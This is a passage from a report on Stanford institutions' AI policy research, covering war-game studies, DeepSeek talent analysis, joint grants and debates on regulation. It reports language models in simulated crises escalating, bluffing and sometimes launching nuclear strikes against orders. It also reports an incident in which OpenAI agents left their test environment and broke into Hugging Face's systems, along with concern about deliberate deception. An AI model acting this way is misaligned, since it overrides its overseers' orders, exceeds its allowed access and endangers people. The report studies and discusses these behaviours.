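Hoover seems to have dropped out after the first volume. The second, on the economics of very powerful AI, came out in December 2025 with 21 essays. Project Liberty Institute's announcement, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025), credits the whole series to the Lab, with support from HAI and Project Liberty Institute. It names Brynjolfsson as the series' faculty lead and does not mention Hoover, Rice or the Cyber Policy Center. Pentland and Schmidt each contributed an essay.

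The change of subject doesn't explain Hoover's absence well, since economics is one of Hoover's best-known fields. Nobody has given a public reason. Brynjolfsson's Lab had been central to the project from the beginning, and the simplest explanation is that it carried on with a different partner.

### Experts and language models in a simulated crisis

Hoover and FSI collaborated more closely on the war-game study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024). It examined whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same choices as national security experts in a military crisis.

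All six authors listed Stanford affiliations. Jacquelyn Schneider and Jacob Ganz belonged to Hoover's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. Max Lamparth, Oriana Skylar Mastro and Harold Trinkunas were at CISAC. Lamparth also belonged to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, as did Anthony Corso. Hoover funded Schneider, and CISAC helped fund Lamparth and Trinkunas.

The researchers recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

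In the first move, the players chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, which had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalated or held steady. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, and the designers made sure no choice was clearly best.

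The researchers then gave the same game to three OpenAI models. A single model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six and chose the team's actions. They ran each set-up 80 times.

| Players | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | n/a | 94% | 65% |
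| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the experts on the most actions. It was also the most confrontational, and the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. Counting matches gives every action equal weight, but in a crisis a few actions matter far more than the rest.

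In the first move, every model chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though the table shows that the experts were fairly aggressive themselves. The researchers worried more about how much the results depended on the choice of model and on the instructions. When they added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

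The simulated discussions were poor. The imaginary advisers made short statements and almost always agreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. That is a serious flaw in a war-gaming tool, since war games are often meant to show how different people behave.

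Lamparth and colleagues advised governments to be cautious about giving such models autonomy or following their strategic advice. The study is limited because its experts leaned towards an American point of view and because a conversation among six people invented by one model does not closely resemble a real one. The team expected better models to improve the simulated discussions, but doubted that further training would make the models' strategic preferences predictable.

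### What newer models do

Later experiments support this caution, though none is an exact replication. Rivera and colleagues, including Lamparth, Schneider and SETR's Anka Reuel, had already tested five models by having them run rival countries during a 14-day crisis. All five escalated at the start, and most occasionally went on to take violent or nuclear action.

Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that better reasoning did not remove the risk and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. The risk still depends heavily on the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes other tests in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta,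 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The most recent of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

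The models no longer showed the harmony of 2024. They bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw. Circumstances still made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one.

Payne says the Stanford study found models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the study's mixed results do not support so strong a claim. Payne's own games show that newer models are more capable strategists. Because the games had no human players, they do not show whether newer models judge more like the experts Hoover and CISAC assembled.

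## Shared grants and separate policy work, 2025 and 2026

Hoover officially launched its Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA), the programme that houses SETR, at Stanford on 16 June 2025. It studies how new technologies change geopolitics, society and the economy, and briefs American government and business leaders. TPA and HAI have since jointly published research on the Chinese company DeepSeek and funded three projects on AI and geopolitics.

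Stanford's provost, Jenny Martinez, attended the launch with Widom and Studdert, the dean of research, according to Stanford University's *Hoover Institution launches Technology Policy Accelerator to guide U.S. innovation*. Zegart said the TPA's work was about "action" as well as analysis, and she wanted her colleagues to ask where "the herd" was likely to be wrong. Besides AI, the TPA's projects cover biotechnology, space policy and links between start-ups and the Department of Defense.

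### The researchers behind DeepSeek

The TPA began publishing before its launch. In January 2025 DeepSeek unsettled markets with its R1 model, and most of the debate was about chips and costs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) instead examined where DeepSeek's researchers came from. Emerson Johnston was then a master's student in international policy at Stanford.

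They looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five technical papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They found usable records for 211 and known affiliations for 201, then wrote software to reconstruct each person's career from the institutions listed over the years. In June 2026 they repeated the exercise with two more papers, the Hoover Institution reported.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
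|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 197 of the 201, or 98 per cent, had held a Chinese affiliation at some point. Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and only three of them still had an American affiliation. Zegart and Johnston concluded that export controls and spending on computing could not protect the American lead alone, because China now trains much of its own talent.

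The data show where people worked but not why they moved, and Zegart and Johnston acknowledge that intentions are hard to read from affiliations. The catalogue may also have confused some researchers with namesakes. It lists surprising current employers for people who had just written DeepSeek papers, including Boston Children's Hospital and a company called Health First. Such errors would exaggerate the researchers' American ties. Correcting them would probably strengthen the finding about homegrown talent and weaken the one about people who trained in America and went home.

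Zegart and Johnston also rejected the idea that DeepSeek's staff were novices. The 31 people credited on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 authors of a report on OpenAI's o1 model. But the median for DeepSeek's whole group was 249, so on citations the comparison favours DeepSeek only if its core team is set against OpenAI's full list. (On the h-index, another measure of a researcher's output, DeepSeek's whole group was slightly ahead, at 7 against 6.)

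In the 2026 update, the share of people with known affiliations fell from 90 to 76 per cent, so the small drop in the all-Chinese share means little. Citations rose partly because other researchers heavily cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

Hoover published the original study as a TPA white paper, with HAI named on the cover as a collaborator. A month later HAI issued a short version for policymakers, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), in which Zegart and Johnston urged the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and to improve science and mathematics teaching in schools. The brief gives the share of researchers with a Chinese affiliation as 89 per cent, but the count in the full study gives 98 per cent. CISAC also lists the study and refers readers to Hoover's website for the rest.

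In *The 2026 US Talent Report*, published on 28 September 2026, Johnston and Zegart assessed how well the United States develops, attracts and keeps people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They warned that its advantages over China are narrowing rapidly, according to Stanford HAI's *International Affairs, International Security, International Development*.

### The 2026 grants on AI and geopolitics

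In April 2026 HAI and the TPA invited Stanford researchers to apply for one-year grants of up to $25,000 or up to $100,000. The terms divided the work more explicitly than those of any earlier joint project. The *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* required each team to have one lead from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities. Each team also had to plan at least one scholarly article and one product for policymakers, such as a policy brief or an op-ed. HAI staff would help to develop the policy product, and policy staff at both institutions would then help to circulate the findings.

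Applicants also had to promise "actionable recommendations", so SETR's rule against specific recommendations evidently does not cover everything Hoover and HAI do together. Any advice that comes from the grants will be the researchers' own, as in *The Digitalist Papers*.

Three teams won $100,000 each. Their projects run from August 2026 to 31 July 2027, according to the Hoover Institution. None has reported results yet.

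Zegart and Mykel Kochenderfer, who teaches aeronautics and astronautics, are working on nuclear proliferation. Analysts already use AI to search satellite images for nuclear sites. Kochenderfer and Zegart want AI agents to combine such images with video, photographs and documents in several languages to find illicit purchases and undeclared facilities. They also plan a standard test of the system's reliability. The test may matter as much as the agents, since a false alarm about a secret nuclear programme could do a lot of harm.

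Michael Tomz, a political scientist, and Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, are comparing public opinion of AI in the United States and China. Surveys consistently find more enthusiasm for AI in China, but researchers know little about why. Tomz and Yang are building CrossInterviewer, an AI system that will interview people in Chinese or English and adapt its questions to their answers. One difficulty with this method is that people will be giving their opinions of AI to an AI system. The interviews will cover AI in general, its use at work, and whether developers should let anyone download their models. The part on work extends an earlier study that Yang co-wrote about American workers in 104 occupations.

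The last team, Jennifer Pan of the communication department and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, is studying AI agents in politics. An interest group can use agents to write thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, and the agency that receives them can use other agents to summarise them. Models from different countries handle politically sensitive material differently, so a model's origin might affect what an official finally reads. Pan and Koyejo will test this on the files of completed US-China trade proceedings, examining what teams of agents write and what the summaries retain. They also plan to publish a dataset of political agents that identifies the model each one uses, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026). The results could help governments decide whether to require disclosure of a model's origin.

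All three technical leads come from departments in the School of Engineering, which is not a funder. Zegart is the only lead the announcements describe as a Hoover fellow, so Hoover seems to be helping to pay for two projects led entirely from elsewhere in the university. This resembles the closer work with scientists that Rice had promised the Faculty Senate.

The selection process is less clear. The call promised a review for "merit and alignment with the call", but named no reviewers and gave no rule for applications from the funders' own leaders. Zegart held senior posts at both funders when her team won, as head of the TPA and an associate director of HAI. The call had also given monitoring "illicit nuclear activities" as an example of a suitable project.

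None of this shows that the award was undeserved. The project suits Zegart's expertise and fits the call closely, and she may have taken no part in the decision. But both announcements quote her welcoming the winners without mentioning that she runs the TPA. Stating who judged the applications would have made clear whether she took part.

HAI and the TPA jointly fund the grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Research Grants*, which does not specify how much each contributes. The two announcements mention no disagreement over funding or credit, though such announcements rarely would.

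### Hoover's own projects

In early 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave the TPA $2.5 million, more than eight times the value of the three joint grants, to start a project of its own, the Tech Futures Lab. The lab will run war games and other exercises in which officials, scientists, investors and executives imagine how technologies might develop. Zegart, who leads the lab with Lin, told the Hoover Institution that "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture" too often drove discussion of technological risk.

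Maria Langan Riekhof, a former intelligence official who once led the CIA's Red Cell, is helping to develop the lab. The agency created the Red Cell after the September 2001 attacks to challenge accepted assumptions. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) set out a provisional framework for the lab's work. They count a development as a strategic surprise if it unexpectedly overturns the assumptions behind a country's plans, changes a whole field and demands a major response. DeepSeek is one of their examples, because American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

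Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that surprise can come from timing, a new use for an old technology, very fast adoption, or side effects that take decades to appear, and that often it is not the invention itself that surprises. Hobby drones, for instance, became weapons in Ukraine. They admit that their definition depends partly on how policymakers react, which makes it hard to apply in advance. On a strict reading, a government that ignored a serious development would not have suffered a strategic surprise.

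On 2 December 2026 Hoover announced *Charting a Course through the Storm*, a policy agenda for the most advanced AI systems in 2027. Philip Zelikow, a historian and Hoover senior fellow, wrote it on behalf of a Hoover team after months of work that included private workshops with leading companies, governments and outside experts.

Zelikow believes there is too little time to wait for formal federal regulation. He wants companies to sponsor an independent nonprofit institute that would pool good engineering practice and share standards as they develop. The institute would have to cover the whole AI system, not just a few developers, because he sees danger both in future rogue models and in the cyber threats that companies and governments already face.

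He also wants Washington to act as it would in a crisis, using powers and money it already has. It should make its pre-release reviews of AI models more transparent and create a joint warning centre that combines domestic and foreign intelligence, according to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*.

An industry-sponsored institute could start work sooner than a new federal agency. It would also depend on the companies whose practices it was meant to improve, so its independence would need protection.

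According to the Hoover Institution, Zelikow's previous AI report, from December 2024, had three outside co-authors: Eric Schmidt, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### HAI and FSI on their own

HAI's best-known separate work is the AI Index, which the Associated Press cited in a September 2026 report on China closing the technological gap with the United States. HAI's researchers also study China without Hoover. Manning co-wrote a December 2025 brief on the many Chinese models besides DeepSeek that anyone can download. In July 2026, Landay and three colleagues advised governments to manage their dependence on foreign AI rather than seek complete self-sufficiency.

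On 22 September 2026 HAI held a discussion on whether AI can be slowed down. Russell Wald, now HAI's executive director, moderated, and the speakers were Yang, Rob Reich and the physicist Surya Ganguli. They began with an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Yang said that hundreds of agents had worked together for an extended period. Ganguli said that groups of models can develop properties that single models lack, and that the science of such groups is only beginning.

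Reich worried more about what looked like deliberate deception. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* quotes him as saying, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." The speakers thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made slowing down difficult. Their proposals included independent testing, more transparency, public oversight and much more research into how AI behaves.

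A month later, on 22 October, FSI released an episode of its podcast, *World Class*, in which Kahl interviewed Zegart about the same incident and other subjects. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) lists among these the need for independent testing of frontier models and what the Hugging Face break-in reveals about concentrated corporate power. They also discussed the danger of a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. Zegart said she was finishing her second book with Rice, on political risk.

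FSI's security work covers much besides AI, including the wars in Ukraine and Iran and a possible war over Taiwan. At Stanford's 2026 reunion, Kahl led a panel of FSI scholars on these threats. Drew Endy, who is also a Hoover science fellow, warned that AI was making it easier to create biological weapons, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Foreign Policy*. Some speakers have posts at both FSI and Hoover even when the two are not working as partners.

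### Views on regulation and China

The sharpest disagreement over China is between two Hoover senior fellows, who published working papers on AI in June 2026 with nearly opposite conclusions about arms control. Each paper carries a notice that the views are the author's and not Hoover's.

The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) for a rapid move to détente with China through AI arms control. He sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He compares them with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s, which brought the world close to war before Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their weapons. He thinks less rivalry between Washington and Beijing would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

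Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that a broad treaty would be futile for three reasons. First, compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, but anyone can copy a model in seconds, and training one looks from outside like any other heavy computing. Second, governments would have strong military reasons to cheat. Finally, voters would not accept restraint for long because AI has so many benefits, for example in medicine and farming.

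Koonin's argument depends on whether AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that made nuclear inspection possible. It is strongest for small models, which people can train on rented computers, and weaker for the most advanced ones. Ferguson's list of limits on the race includes chip factories, the machines that make advanced chips, and electricity supply. These are physical, so inspectors could in principle count them. Counting them would not remove the incentive to cheat, however, and Ferguson's historical comparison does not by itself show how an agreement on software would work.

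Koonin would accept some narrow agreements on fully autonomous lethal weapons, the design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on nuclear command systems. The chairs of SETR also favour cooperation with China on such dangers. Koonin's model is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but inspectors there check a physical product. By his own reasoning, an AI system that designs a pathogen would be as hard to detect as any other AI system.

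In 2024, Zelikow and his co-authors thought past arms control was a poor template for AI and proposed a defensive coalition of countries, with cooperation among AI producers and a wider group worried about the risks. Zegart and Johnston treat China mainly as a competitor for talent.

These scholars differ less on domestic policy. Koonin opposes approval before release, but he would require AI companies in the United States to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to give a government body confidential access. This is close to the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li of HAI led with Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. That report backed no particular bill. The speakers at HAI's September discussion also wanted independent testing, so outside scrutiny has support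 across the institutions. Koonin disagrees with many advocates of regulation when he argues that rules which slow Western companies but not their rivals are "strategic abdication".

Scholars also disagree about open models, and again their views do not divide by institution. In a Hoover Institution discussion of DeepSeek, Zegart and her Hoover colleague Elizabeth Economy considered the case for a more open American approach to research and recommended a national computing system for universities. Landay, at HAI, wants to go beyond downloadable models and make AI fully open source for science and society. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, by Zelikow and his co-authors, warns that powerful downloadable models create special risks and argues that governments must be able to evaluate the dangers themselves before anyone deploys such models.
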